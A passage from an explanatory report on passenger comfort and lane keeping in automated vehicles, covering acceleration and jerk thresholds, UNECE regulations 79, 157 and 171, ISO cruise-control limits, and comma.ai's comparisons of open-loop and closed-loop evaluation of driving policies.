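The researchers' own model did best, at 0.75, but it had more inputs: jerk, direction and the shape of the push as well as acceleration. It cannot rate an ordinary drive because it works only for the two shapes in the experiment, and researchers would have to collect new ratings for any other shape.

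### Limits from trains and public transport

The Delft acceleration limits are close to much older ones. *A Survey of Longitudinal Acceleration Comfort Studies in Ground Transportation Vehicles* (Hoberock, 1976), written for the US Department of Transportation, reviewed eleven studies of starting and braking. De Winkel and colleagues also summarise Förstberg's 2000 thesis on sideways motion in Swedish trains, which gives the levels at which 20% and 50% of passengers reported discomfort.

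| Limit | Direction | Acceleration (m/s²) | Jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delft, end of "So-so" | forward | 1.23 | none given |
| Delft, end of "So-so" | sideways | 0.98 | none given |
| Hoberock, acceptable in public transport | forward and braking | 1.08 to 1.47 | 2.94 |
| Swedish trains, 20% uncomfortable | sideways | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Swedish trains, 50% uncomfortable | sideways | 1.18 | 0.60 |

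The accelerations all lie between 0.8 and 1.5 m/s², but the highest jerk limit is seven times the lowest. Part of the spread comes from differences in how the data were smoothed. When Förstberg filtered the same kind of data differently, the thresholds were 0.52 m/s² for acceleration and 1.18 m/s³ for jerk.

Hoberock warned that the eleven studies differed too widely to show that passengers would accept any particular combination of acceleration and jerk. None tested whether its results were repeatable or how the test's length affected them. His range applies to public transport, where people may be standing, and he thought higher accelerations might also be acceptable.

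People who drive themselves often brake harder than 0.15 g (1.47 m/s²), the top of Hoberock's range for public transport. He describes an experiment in which researchers hid an accelerometer in the boot of a University of Michigan pool car. Deceleration exceeded 0.15 g in 35% of 8,934 brake applications.

The Japanese railway tests in Hoberock's survey are a useful comparison with the Delft experiment because they varied jerk without shortening the whole event as much. About 40 students rode in a train that braked from 70 km/h at a steady rate, and the researchers controlled how abruptly the braking ended. In these tests, the ratings did get worse as jerk rose. Matsui took the third of five rating categories as the limit for normal braking. The average student facing forwards reached this limit at a deceleration of 1.9 m/s² or a final jerk of 11.8 m/s³.

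Matsui's limits fall to 1.4 m/s² for acceleration and 2.9 m/s³ for jerk if they allow for a student one standard deviation more sensitive than average. That cuts the acceleration limit by about a quarter and the jerk limit by three quarters. As in Delft, people differed much more in their sensitivity to jerk than to acceleration.

A limit also depends on what the researchers ask. *Thresholds, comfort and maximum acceptability of horizontal accelerations associated with car driving* (Wertheim and Hogema, 1997) distinguishes the least acceleration people can feel, the most they find comfortable and the most they will accept. In another of the Japanese tests, people who felt a deceleration strongly did not necessarily find it unacceptable.

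Ratings also depend on who gives them. In American tests of small automated trains in the 1970s, male transport specialists in nine out of ten comparisons rated the motion milder than other men did. Engineers who judge a car's ride themselves may therefore underestimate how rough it feels to others.

Railway engineers avoid some of these problems by estimating the percentage of passengers who will be uncomfortable, which allows for disagreement among passengers, unlike a single pass-or-fail limit. According to Kufver, their index for sudden events comes from tests in which passengers voted on a five-point scale, and it gives the percentage who chose "uncomfortable" or "very uncomfortable". CEN-CENELEC's *Enhancing Railway Passenger Ride Comfort with EN 12299:2024* (2024) explains that EN 12299, the European standard for rail comfort, uses separate indices for continuous vibration and for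 the transition into a curve.

### Braking on a test track

The simulator pushes were short and unexpected, whereas a passenger usually sees a stop sign before the car brakes for it. *User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving* (Horn, Rossner and colleagues, 2024) tested longer braking in a real automated car on a test track in Germany. The car braked for two bends, a speed limit sign and a stop sign, in three different ways.

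| Braking profile | Peak deceleration | Jerk as braking builds up |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 1.0 m/s² | 0.6 m/s³ |
| Two steps, gentle | 0.5, then 1.0 m/s² | 1.0, then 0.3 m/s³ |
| Two steps, firm | 0.5, then 1.5 m/s² | 1.0, then 0.6 m/s³ |

Horn and colleagues based the two-step profiles on the driving of a professional chauffeur, who eased off the accelerator, let the car coast for about two seconds and then braked.

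Of the 36 participants, 34 gave complete ratings on a scale from 1 (uncomfortable) to 7 (comfortable). Every profile averaged above 6, which left little room for the profiles to differ. The differences between them fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

These ratings are hard to reconcile with the Delft thresholds. A backward push of 1.0 m/s² in the simulator would be "So-so" and one of 1.5 m/s² would be "Bad", but passengers on the track found braking at both levels comfortable. The two studies used different scales, so their ratings can't be compared exactly, but the gap is large enough that nobody should use the Delft labels unadjusted to grade a car on the road. Passengers on the track could usually see why the car was slowing, and the braking built up far more gradually than the simulator's pushes.

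Participants ranked the gentle two-step profile first significantly more often than the firm one, but not significantly more often than the one-step profile. Some called the one-step and firm profiles "jerky", and nobody described physical discomfort after the gentle profile when they were watching the road. Horn and colleagues attribute this partly to a lower initial jerk. But in their figures, the gentle profile began with a higher jerk than the one-step profile, 1.0 against 0.6 m/s³. Its jerk was lower only in the second step, when the car was braking harder. Ranking by peak jerk would therefore put the gentle profile below the one-step profile, even though participants did not prefer the one-step profile.

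The participants also rode while playing a game on a smartphone, which cut the share of time they looked at the road from 72% to 7%. Their comfort ratings did not change significantly, and 11 could not tell at least two of the profiles apart. Some preferred firmer braking at the stop sign because they wanted to get going again. The most comfortable braking for the same passenger may therefore depend on what the passenger is doing and where the car is.

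Researchers at NIST, the American standards institute, have since proposed a common procedure for such tests. In *Experimental Setup for the Comfort Evaluation in Automated Vehicle* (Guo, Kedia and colleagues, 2026), they vary the initial speed and the distance available for stopping, and record acceleration, jerk and braking duration. The duration distinguishes a brief jolt from a longer one with the same peak jerk.

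The stopping distance limits how gently a car can brake. To stop from speed v within a distance d, the car must decelerate at an average of at least v²/2d over that distance. From 50 km/h, that is 1.2 m/s² over 80 m but 3.2 m/s² over 30 m. A policy that detects a red light late cannot stop comfortably, however smoothly it applies the brakes.

### Motion sickness

Discomfort from a single push is different from motion sickness, which builds up over a journey. De Winkel and colleagues associate sickness with slow motions that continue for a long time. Such motions produce little jerk. For example, a car that sways from side to side every five seconds with a peak acceleration of 0.5 m/s² has a peak jerk of only 0.63 m/s³, so it would pass a limit of 0.9 m/s³ however long the swaying lasted.

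Wijlens, van Paassen and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Motion Sickness by Manipulating an Autonomous Vehicle's Accelerations*, studied sickness in another Delft simulator. Participants took two simulated 30-minute rides along the same 22 km road with 52 curves. One ride had stronger acceleration and braking but weaker sideways acceleration, as when a driver slows down for each curve and speeds up after it. The other ride had the reverse.

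The ride with more acceleration and braking seemed to make people sicker, with a final score of 1.19 on the Misery Scale of symptoms, against 0.80 for the other ride. Both scores are low, and the researchers say only that the results suggest a difference. Still, in the push experiment, sideways acceleration was the hardest to tolerate, and a developer who therefore made the car slow down for every bend might make passengers sicker by adding braking and acceleration.

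Tilting trains, which lean into curves so that passengers feel less sideways acceleration, pose a similar problem. Persson and Kufver explain in *Strategies For Less Motion Sickness On Tilting Trains* that too much tilt makes sensitive passengers sick, while too little exposes passengers to uncomfortable sideways acceleration and jerk. EN 12299 doesn't cover motion sickness, so a train can score well on its comfort indices and still make people sick.

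Carsickness is likely to become more common as cars drive themselves. Wijlens and colleagues estimate that about a third of people in cars are passengers and that nearly six in ten passengers get carsick, while drivers rarely do. By these estimates, about 20% of people in cars get carsick today, and this could rise to about 60% if automation turned every driver into a passenger.

### Feeling unsafe

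Passengers can also be uncomfortable because they think the car is about to hit something. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues, 2025) separated this fear from the effects of the motion itself. In a moving simulator in Leuven, Belgium, 32 people rode round a bend and stopped at a stop sign, in either a calm or a more dynamic driving style. In half the conditions, a pedestrian crossed in front of the car. The motion came from recordings of a real car and was the same with and without the pedestrian, except that the car waited longer for the pedestrian to cross.

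The participants turned a knob throughout the ride to show how comfortable they felt. The pedestrian made no difference with the calm style but doubled the drop in comfort with the dynamic style. A score based only on acceleration and jerk up to the stop would be the same with or without the pedestrian.

Before the later rides, the experimenters falsely told participants that the car might hit the pedestrian, which may have made them more anxious than ordinary passengers. But they gave this warning for both driving styles, so it does not by itself explain why the pedestrian mattered only in the dynamic one.

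In a 2024 test-track study by Carlowitz and colleagues, passengers generally preferred gentle braking but accepted harder braking when they understood that the car was giving way to a pedestrian who had appeared unexpectedly. In both experiments, comfort depended on how passengers interpreted the situation as well as on how the car moved.

Recent research on public roads has focused more on these interpretations than on jerk. For *How do older passengers of automated vehicles experience comfort on road?*, Peng, Öztürk and colleagues (2026) took 27 people over 60 on a 7 km ride through Delft and interviewed them afterwards. The passengers believed the van was driving itself, but a driver hidden behind a screen controlled it. Some felt at ease even though the ride was physically uncomfortable, which a single comfort rating would not reveal. The drivers were all told to drive smoothly, so the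 interviews cannot show how comfort would change with jerk on a real road.

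## UN rules for automated steering: legal limits on lane keeping and jerk

In Europe, Japan and many other countries, a carmaker needs official approval before it can sell a car that steers itself. National authorities check the car against regulations from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Some of these regulations limit lateral acceleration and jerk, and all of them forbid the car from drifting across a lane marking. None gives a figure for where in the lane the car should normally drive.

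### Regulation No. 79: staying between the lines

UN Regulation No. 79 covers steering equipment, including systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver holds the wheel. Under its 2018 revision, the manufacturer declares the highest lateral acceleration at which the system can hold the lane. The declared value can be at most 3 m/s² for a passenger car, about three times the lateral acceleration that people in the Delft simulator found acceptable. The limit for buses and heavier lorries is 2.5 m/s². The car must not cross a lane marking as long as the bend requires less lateral acceleration than the declared value.

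A manufacturer can also declare a low maximum lateral acceleration. Between 60 and 100 km/h, the minimum is 0.5 m/s². At 100 km/h, a car with that value only has to hold its lane on bends with a radius of more than about 1.5 km, compared with 260 m for a car with a declared value of 3 m/s². Below 60 km/h the minimum is zero, so a manufacturer can meet the rule without declaring that the system can follow any bend.

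In the main test, the car drives at constant speed round a bend in a marked lane at least 3.5 m wide, and the driver applies no force to the wheel. The bend must require between 80% and 90% of the declared lateral acceleration. For a declared value of 2 m/s² at 72 km/h, the radius must be 222 to 250 m. The car passes if it crosses no lane marking and keeps within the jerk limit. A second test uses a bend that is too tight for the system. The car must still keep within the limits on acceleration and jerk, but it does not have to stay in its lane. The manufacturer can use documents to show that the system also complies at speeds the testers did not try.

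A car could drive badly and still meet these limits. Suppose a 1.8 m wide car on a straight road weaves 80 cm to each side of the lane's centre every ten seconds. It never touches a marking in a 3.5 m lane. Its lateral acceleration peaks at 0.32 m/s² and its jerk at 0.2 m/s³, both far below the limits. But its SDLP is 57 cm, more than twice the 22 cm average of drivers who had drunk alcohol in the Dutch road tests.

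Regulation No. 79 sets a numerical limit on sideways movement in one special case. If an emergency steering system swerves where a lane marking is missing, it may move the car at most 75 cm towards the unmarked side. Testers measure this from the car's position when the swerve began, not from the lane's centre.

The 2018 revision also requires cars that can change lanes automatically at the driver's request to aim for the middle of the lane, but it sets no tolerance. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2021), a page from a website that tracks vehicle rules, records an amendment that, from January 2022, aligned the lane-centring provisions with Regulation No. 157. That regulation requires stable motion rather than centring, so the amendment probably relaxed the centring requirement.

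### Half a second of jerk

Regulation No. 79 limits lateral jerk to 5 m/s³, averaged over a moving window of half a second. The average depends only on the lateral acceleration a at the start and end of the window:

average jerk = [a(t + 0.5) − a(t)]/0.5

Lateral acceleration therefore must not change by more than 2.5 m/s² between any two moments half a second apart, whether the change is gradual or sudden. A jump of 2.4 m/s² in a twentieth of a second is a jerk of 48 m/s³, but if the acceleration then holds steady, the half-second average is 4.8 m/s³ and the car passes.

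Some vibrations don't count toward the limit. If a car shakes from side to side twice a second with a peak acceleration of 1 m/s², its jerk peaks at 12.6 m/s³. But its acceleration returns to the same value every half second, so its average jerk over that time is always zero.

Averaging jerk over a half-second window reduces the effect of noise. If each acceleration reading has an independent error of 0.1 m/s², then jerk calculated from successive readings at 100 Hz has an error of 14 m/s³, which is well above the limit. The error in the half-second average is only 0.28 m/s³. GlobalAutoRegs' *Consolidated Revisions and Amendments* lists later changes that require at least 100 readings a second and specify the filter for lateral acceleration. Two laboratories that test the same car should therefore get similar results, which can't be assumed for most of the jerk figures in research papers.

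Under Regulation No. 79, the limit is meant to keep the steering manageable for the driver and prevent unexpected behaviour, not to measure comfort. For the same reason, the driver must be able to override the system with a force of no more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag.

During an automatic lane change, the system may add at most 1 m/s² to the lateral acceleration produced by the road's curvature. On the smooth lane-change curve used earlier for a 3.5 m lane, a lane change must therefore take at least 4.7 seconds. At that duration the jerk peaks at only 1.3 m/s³, so the jerk limit has no effect. Regulation No. 79 also requires a passenger car to cross the marking in less than five seconds. The same curve meets that requirement even if the whole lane change takes about 18 seconds, which most drivers behind would find very slow.

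### "Stable" in Regulations No. 157 and No. 171

Two newer regulations cover systems that control speed as well as steering. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) applies to driver control assistance systems, which a driver must supervise at all times. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies to automated lane keeping systems, which drive the vehicle themselves on motorway-type roads at up to 130 km/h and hand control back to the driver when they reach their limits. Regulation No. 157 first came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it.

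| Regulation | Lane position | Lateral acceleration | Lateral jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 79, lane keeping (2018 revision) | must not cross a marking | declared by the manufacturer, up to 3 m/s² | 5 m/s³ over half a second |
| No. 171 | must help keep a "stable position" and not leave the lane | declared by the manufacturer, up to 3 m/s² | 5 m/s³ over half a second |
| No. 157 | must not cross a marking unintentionally; must aim for "stable" motion | no figure for ordinary lane keeping | no figure for ordinary lane keeping |

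The word "stable" helps rule out the weaving car described above, since few people would call an 80 cm swing to each side stable. But neither regulation defines the word numerically. A 20 cm swing is probably acceptable, and the authority has to decide about anything between 20 and 80 cm.

The introduction to Regulation No. 171 also explains that a system must always meet a requirement that begins "shall", whereas "shall aim to" means that it should generally do so but may not always succeed. Regulation No. 157 uses "shall" for staying in the lane and "shall aim to" for stable motion. If authorities read Regulation No. 157 the same way, a system might still comply if the car sometimes wobbles within its lane, but would fail if the car crossed a line.

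The lane-keeping test in Regulation No. 157 lasts at least five minutes for systems limited to 60 km/h. It includes a vehicle ahead that swerves within the lane and another that drives close alongside. The car must stay in its lane and keep a stable motion. The regulation also requires the system to adjust its speed or lane position, if necessary, when a vehicle is beside it. A car that always kept to the centre could therefore do worse than one that moved over within the lane. The system may deliberately cross a marking, for example to drive round an obstacle or make way for an ambulance.

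### Limits for cruise control

ISO, the international standards body, sets limits for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a chosen speed or a safe distance behind the vehicle ahead. ISO 22179, from 2009, covered systems that work down to a standstill. ISO later merged it into the general cruise-control standard, ISO 15622. The limits depend on speed and change gradually between the two speeds in the table.

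| Limit | Below 18 km/h | Above 72 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 4.0 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² |
| Deceleration, averaged over 2 seconds | 5.0 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² |
| Jerk as braking builds up, averaged over 1 second | 5.0 m/s³ | 2.5 m/s³ |

At high speed, braking may increase by at most 2.5 m/s² in one second. Regulation No. 79 allows the same change in sideways acceleration in half a second, although people in the Delft experiment tolerated sideways pushes less well than forward ones.

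Comfort researchers have criticised ISO 22179 for giving no empirical grounds for its values. It is therefore unclear whether 2.5 m/s³ is the point where passengers complain, the point where drivers behind struggle to react, or a compromise within the committee. The limits may still be sensible for a system with a driver in charge, who can brake harder when necessary. But a developer who uses them as comfort thresholds for a learned driving policy is assuming a link to passenger comfort that the standard does not demonstrate.

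### A driver as the standard

Some rules instead compare the car with a human driver. Regulation No. 157 uses a simulation of a "competent and careful human driver" to separate the collisions a system should prevent from those it cannot. It offers two models of this driver as guidance.

In the first model, the driver starts to pay attention when the centre of another car is more than 37.5 cm from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then reaches a deceleration of 7.6 m/s² within 0.6 seconds. That is an average jerk of 12.7 m/s³, so even a careful driver sometimes has to brake violently. In the second model, the driver anticipates the danger, brakes gently at first and never brakes harder than 6 m/s². The same crash can be preventable under one model but not the other, even though both are supposed to represent a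 competent and careful driver.

The regulation allows 37.5 cm for a car's normal wandering. A driver who is centred on average and has an SDLP of 18 cm would exceed this about 4% of the time. UNECE applies the figure only to the other vehicle, though it could have used a similar one to define stable lane keeping.

For a car that cuts in at a steady, lower speed, Regulation No. 157 goes further and gives a formula. The automated car must avoid a collision if

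TTC > v/(2 × 6) + 0.35

Here v is the difference in speed in m/s. TTC, the time to collision in seconds, is the gap divided by v when the other car's front tyre is 30 cm over the line. The first term allows for braking at 6 m/s² and the second for a delay of 0.35 seconds. If the automated car is going 60 km/h and the other 30 km/h, the limit is 1.04 seconds, or a gap of 8.7 m. The rule applies only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

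The formula makes it clear when the automated car must avoid the crash. It requires this at a gap of 9 m but not at 8 m, although the system still has a general duty to avoid any collision that it safely can. To get this answer, UNECE had to choose a specific manoeuvre and specific braking. The driver models also cover only three situations: a car cutting in, a car pulling out to reveal an obstacle, and a car ahead braking suddenly, so they don't apply to a cyclist at a junction, for example.

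The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets its driving standard in words rather than numbers. It requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. British courts already apply a similar test to people under the Road Traffic Act 1988, which defines driving as careless if it falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver.

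Unlike a limit on lateral offset, a court can take the circumstances into account. It can approve of a driver who moves over for a cyclist but find the same move careless when a lorry is coming the other way.

Someone has to judge in each case whether the driving was careful and competent. Two magistrates may disagree, and a developer cannot calculate in advance what either will decide. A court judges one past incident, but an authority that approves a car has to judge millions of miles of driving that have not happened yet, so it will need tests, each with a pass mark. The standard is also stricter than matching the average driver. Crash statistics include drunk and distracted drivers, so a car could crash less often than the average driver and still be less safe than a careful and competent one.

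The UK standard concerns safety, so it doesn't cover everything that passengers would call good driving. A car that brakes too sharply at every junction could meet it as long as the braking endangered nobody. A numerical limit on jerk would at least detect the sharp braking.

### The new rules in late 2026

UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving systems on 24 June 2026 (Global Issues, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The regulations are due to take effect in January 2027, and their basic requirement is the absence of unreasonable risk (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026).

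That requirement doesn't specify a quantity or a driver, so much depends on how authorities check it. According to People's Daily Online's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), manufacturers must have audited safety processes for the system's whole life. An audit can cover many more situations than a test on one bend, but the auditor has to judge whether the manufacturer's evidence is good enough.

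The UK is also still working out the details of its approach. The Department for Transport called for evidence on the safety principles in June 2025, and the government planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

Individual countries may set more specific limits. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China, the European Union, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan developed the global technical regulation together. China's industry ministry is now writing mandatory national standards based on it, with more detailed technical requirements for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions.

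## comma.ai's lane tests: matching recorded driving without holding the lane

In the UN tests, a car drives itself around a bend. Researchers who train driving policies often use a cheaper method, open-loop evaluation, which measures how closely a policy's output matches recorded human driving. In 2025 the American company comma.ai tested three policies both this way and in simulation. The policy that best matched the human driving was the only one that could not reliably stay in its lane in simulation.

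### Forty-five policies in CARLA

Researchers already had reason to distrust tests on recorded driving. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 policies to imitate an automated expert in the CARLA simulator, varying the training data, network size and training method. The policies only steered, while the expert's program controlled the throttle and brake. Each policy attempted 25 drives in a town and weather not used in its training. The researchers then compared each policy's completion rate with its steering error on recordings.

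| Measure on recordings | Strength of correlation with success |
|---|---|
| Squared steering error | 0.39 |
| Absolute steering error | 0.61 |
| Share of frames where the error exceeds a set fraction of the expert's steering angle | 0.64 |
| Share of frames where policy and expert disagree on left, straight or right | 0.65 |
| Squared error, recordings with disturbed steering | 0.54 |
| Squared error, recordings from three cameras | 0.77 |

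A correlation of 0.39 accounts for only 15% of the variation in success. Two of the policies had the same squared error in the new town, 0.0066, but one completed 4% of its drives and the other completed 56%. In another pair with similar errors, one policy crashed on every drive and the other completed most of them. The policy that crashed had made a large but brief steering error in a turn, which hardly affects an average over a whole recording.

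Codevilla and colleagues expected errors that persist in one direction to do more harm than errors that alternate, so they also summed the errors over successive frames. This did not improve the correlation. Changing the recordings helped much more. The two extra cameras pointed 30° left and right, so their images resembled the view from a car that has turned off course. In the recordings with disturbed steering, the expert had to recover from being pushed. Both changes test how a policy reacts after something has gone wrong.

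For each measure, the researchers left out the worst-scoring half of the policies. The correlations therefore come from different sets of policies, so a small difference, such as 0.64 versus 0.65, means little.

### Three policies and 24 lane tests

comma.ai develops openpilot, open-source software that steers an ordinary car and controls its speed while the driver supervises. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, trained one policy only on recordings of human driving and two others in simulators built from such recordings. They then gave the policies 24 lane-convergence tests, which check whether the car settles into a suitable position in its lane, and 20 lane-change tests, which check whether it can move to another lane. The second set matters because a policy that always returned to its own lane could pass the first set and still be unable to overtake.

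| Policy | Trajectory error | Lane-convergence tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on recordings | 0.361 | 5 of 24 |
| Trained in simulation, lower error | 0.369 | 24 of 24 |
| Trained in simulation, higher error | 0.394 | 24 of 24 |

A developer who chose by trajectory error would have picked the policy that failed 19 of the 24 tests. Its error was 2% and 8% lower than the other two policies' errors.

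The lane tests separate the bad policy from the good ones but cannot rank the good ones. A policy can also pass all 24 tests and still fail in other situations. If the tests were a random sample of situations, a policy that failed one situation in ten would pass all 24 about 8% of the time.

Goff and colleagues let the car settle in any lane position that a human driver would, not just the exact centre. This fits the evidence that competent drivers shift within their lane and that passengers show little sign of minding distance from the centre itself. But someone has to decide which positions a human would choose, and with generous limits, a car that holds a slightly poor line would also pass.

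The position where the car settles also doesn't determine how comfortable the ride is, because returning to that position quickly causes far more jerk than returning slowly, just as in a lane change.

### How small errors accumulate

comma.ai had met this problem in its first steering model, which predicted the steering angle from a camera image. George Hotz, who founded the company, recalls in *Imitation Learning* (geohot, 2023) that it could not even drive straight on a highway. After about ten seconds it drifted to one side of the lane.

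A very small steering error can take a car out of its lane. Suppose a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 m and a steering ratio of 15 to 1 is travelling at 90 km/h with its steering wheel 0.07° off. By simple geometry, that produces a lateral acceleration a of about 0.02 m/s². The car moves sideways by ½at², which is about 1 m after ten seconds. If the car is 1.8 m wide and started in the centre of a 3.5 m lane, it has crossed the line by then.

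A human driver would correct the drift long before that. A policy trained only on recordings often doesn't, for the following reasons:

1. The policy makes a small steering error, which moves the car slightly off the path a human would have taken.
2. The next camera image is therefore slightly different from anything the human driver would have seen at that point.
3. The recordings contain little guidance on getting back. A person who happens to be 10 cm off centre on a straight road will usually just continue straight, so a policy that copies the most likely human action does the same.
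4. The next error adds to the first. As the car moves further away, the images become less familiar and the policy's predictions get worse.

Recordings of good drivers contain few large deviations. The average SDLP in the Dutch road tests was 18 cm. If offsets are normally distributed, a driver with that SDLP is more than half a metre from their usual position only about 0.5% of the time.

A simple model shows why correction matters more than accuracy. Let dₙ be the car's offset at step n and εₙ the sideways shift caused by the policy's latest error. If the policy corrects a share α of the existing offset at each step, then

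dₙ₊₁ = (1 − α)dₙ + εₙ

The table gives the offset for errors of 1 cm, with 20 steps a second. Where the errors are random, it gives the standard deviation.

| Errors | Correction per step | After 10 seconds | After an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | none | 14 cm | 2.7 m |
| Always to the same side | none | 2 m | 720 m |
| Random | 5% | 3 cm | 3 cm |
| Always to the same side | 5% | 20 cm | 20 cm |

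Without correction, even random errors eventually take the car out of its lane. Hotz makes the same argument about steering angles and adds that in practice the errors are nearly always in the same direction. comma.ai's first fix was a second model that located the lane lines, so that the software could steer the car back towards the middle.

All four rows would have the same root-mean-square error on a recording, 1 cm per step. Open-loop evaluation measures ε but hardly tests α, because the recorded car stays on the human's path whatever the policy does. If the human driver was 10 cm off centre and continued straight, a policy that steers back to the centre would get a higher trajectory error for leaving the human's path. This may partly explain why the two policies trained in simulation had slightly higher errors.

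*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) directly measured the effect of moving from recorded to self-driven positions, using a policy called garage at road junctions. When garage was placed at the human driver's recorded positions, the point it planned to reach in two seconds fell outside a 1 m corridor around the human's path in 2–3% of frames. This rose to 12% when garage drove on from positions it had reached itself.

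### Practising recovery in a simulator

A policy can learn to correct its errors if its training includes positions off the human's path, each with a suitable way back. comma.ai's older simulator simulates these positions by estimating the distance to everything in a recorded image and redrawing the scene from a slightly different position. The redrawn images contain flaws, so comma.ai typically keeps the shift below 4 m, according to a company blog post with the same title as the paper, *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025).

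The policy can also learn to judge its position from these flaws instead of from the road, because an image taken on the human driver's path needs no redrawing and the distortion grows as the car moves away from that path. On a real road, where the images have no such distortion, the policy would steer as if the car were always in the right place and never correct its course. A lane test in the same simulator would not reveal this problem.

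comma.ai's newer simulator is a world model, a neural network that generates the next camera images from the previous ones and the car's movement. It also supplies the path that the policy should learn. A network trained only on human paths would have the same trouble returning to them, so comma.ai also shows the world model where the car should be some time later, and the network works out a path that leads there. comma.ai's *openpilot 0.10* (2025) brought this form of teaching to users. The policy's planned path now starts at the car's current position and converges to the centre of the lane.

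For the next version, *openpilot 0.11* (2026), comma.ai extended the convergence test to speed. It started the simulated car on an empty highway at different speeds and checked whether the car settled at a reasonable one. Earlier policies did not settle reliably. The simulator used to train them could reproduce only small changes in speed, so they had seen few examples of recovering from a large speed error.

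### Pushes and real mistakes

Recovering from a push is a slightly different skill from recovering from one's own mistakes. Gao and colleagues took the lane-keeping policy from a September 2026 version of openpilot, which comma.ai did not design for turning at junctions, and trained it to make such turns by changing only 5% of its parameters. The training used recordings first, then positions the policy had reached through its own driving in AlpaSim, one of three simulators that reconstruct real streets. They used only AlpaSim for the second stage, so results from the other two show whether the skill carries over.

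| Simulator | Turns passed as released | Turns passed after both stages |
|---|---|---|
| AlpaSim | 19% | 76% |
| Odyssey | 11% | 56% |
| HUGSIM | 3% | 47% |

Without the examples from its own driving, the policy's pass rate on turns was 9 to 15 percentage points lower, depending on the simulator. These examples therefore account for part of the improvement but not most of it.

They then trained the policy further by pushing the car off its line at junctions and showing the policy how to return. It completed 23 of 27 turns with a push, compared with 14 for a policy trained equally long without pushes. But it did no better than that policy on turns without a push, and its pass rate in HUGSIM was 17 percentage points lower. A policy may likewise do well on a convergence test that starts the car off course and still mishandle the errors it makes itself.

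Lateral offset also missed much of what went wrong in these turns. Gao and colleagues chose turns that three policies normally passed and rotated the car by 4° as it entered the junction. Rotating it in the worse direction for each policy caused 22 failures in 88 turns, while shifting it sideways by 5 cm caused one failure in 176 runs. The rotation was a much larger disturbance, since a car travelling at 8 m/s with a heading error of 4° moves 5 cm sideways in less than a tenth of a second. Still, a test that recorded only the car's offset at the junction entry would have shown no error for the rotated cars.

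### Better measures from recordings

Closed-loop tests take time and a good simulator, so researchers have continued to look for better open-loop measures. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) repeated the 2018 comparison on longer and busier CARLA routes, with 82 policies that controlled speed as well as steering. It measured driving performance with CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations. The link between open-loop measures and driving performance was even weaker than in the 2018 comparison. The measure based on left, straight or right had a correlation of 0.22 with the driving score, and the one based on a fraction of the expert's steering angle had a correlation of 0.56.

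Aich and colleagues suggest that most recorded driving is uneventful, so the average error mainly reflects easy moments. They therefore give more weight to frames where the policy is uncertain. To estimate uncertainty, they run the policy several times on the same frame, each time with a random part of its network switched off, and calculate the variance u of its outputs. The new measure is

UWE = Σₜ βₜ · mean(uᵢ^γ Lₜ,ᵢ)

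where Lₜ,ᵢ is the policy's error in frame i on an ordinary measure t, such as squared or absolute error. The exponent γ sets how strongly uncertainty counts, and the weights β combine the different measures. If γ is 1, an error in a frame with four times the variance counts four times as much.

The new measure had a correlation of 0.69 with the driving score, against 0.61 for the best earlier one. Estimating uncertainty from several separately trained networks instead raised the correlation to 0.80. The researchers optimised the weights β, and some of the gain may come from that fitting.

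The choice of policies could also have raised the correlation. Many of the 82 were versions of the same design, some with 10% to 30% of the network switched off while driving. Such policies may be both uncertain and bad at driving, which would favour this measure. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the correlation was still 0.67 or 0.73 when Aich and colleagues applied one policy's uncertainty weights to all the others, depending on which policy the weights came from.

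The researchers also tested the measure on small real vehicles. It did best in short scenarios with traffic lights and crossing objects. On longer routes along a pedestrian plaza, an unweighted error combining steering and throttle was more closely linked to the driving score. It is still unknown whether the measure works for full-sized cars in traffic.

Other research suggests that what a measure counts matters more than how it weights the frames. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results and again found no reliable link between trajectory error and closed-loop driving score. It reports a rank correlation of −0.36 for seven policies, although the figures it lists give only −0.14. Closed-loop score had a correlation of 0.90, across eight policies, with the NAVSIM score, which counts collisions, staying on the road and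 progress.

Aich and colleagues found that NAVSIM's score did worse than their own measure. Both results may be right, because Wang and colleagues compared finished policies of very different quality, while Aich and colleagues compared many variants of one design. Eight policies are also a small sample, and the same policy's closed-loop score can vary by about 5 points between runs.

A measure can rank policies well and still greatly overstate how well they drive. Gao and colleagues tested four policies whose plans succeeded in 86% to 95% of turns on NAVSIM. When the same policies drove the turns in the three simulators, they passed between 9% and 68%, even though the rule for passing was more lenient. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends at least one measure from real recordings and one closed-loop test in which other traffic reacts.

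### How much driving people leave to openpilot

Goff and colleagues also measured the share of time and the share of distance for which 500 users had openpilot engaged in real use. Drivers can switch the system off whenever they like, so a high share suggests they find it useful. Harald Schäfer, comma.ai's head of autonomy, reports in *Autonomy* (2024) that openpilot drove more than half of all miles in a fleet of over 10,000 devices.

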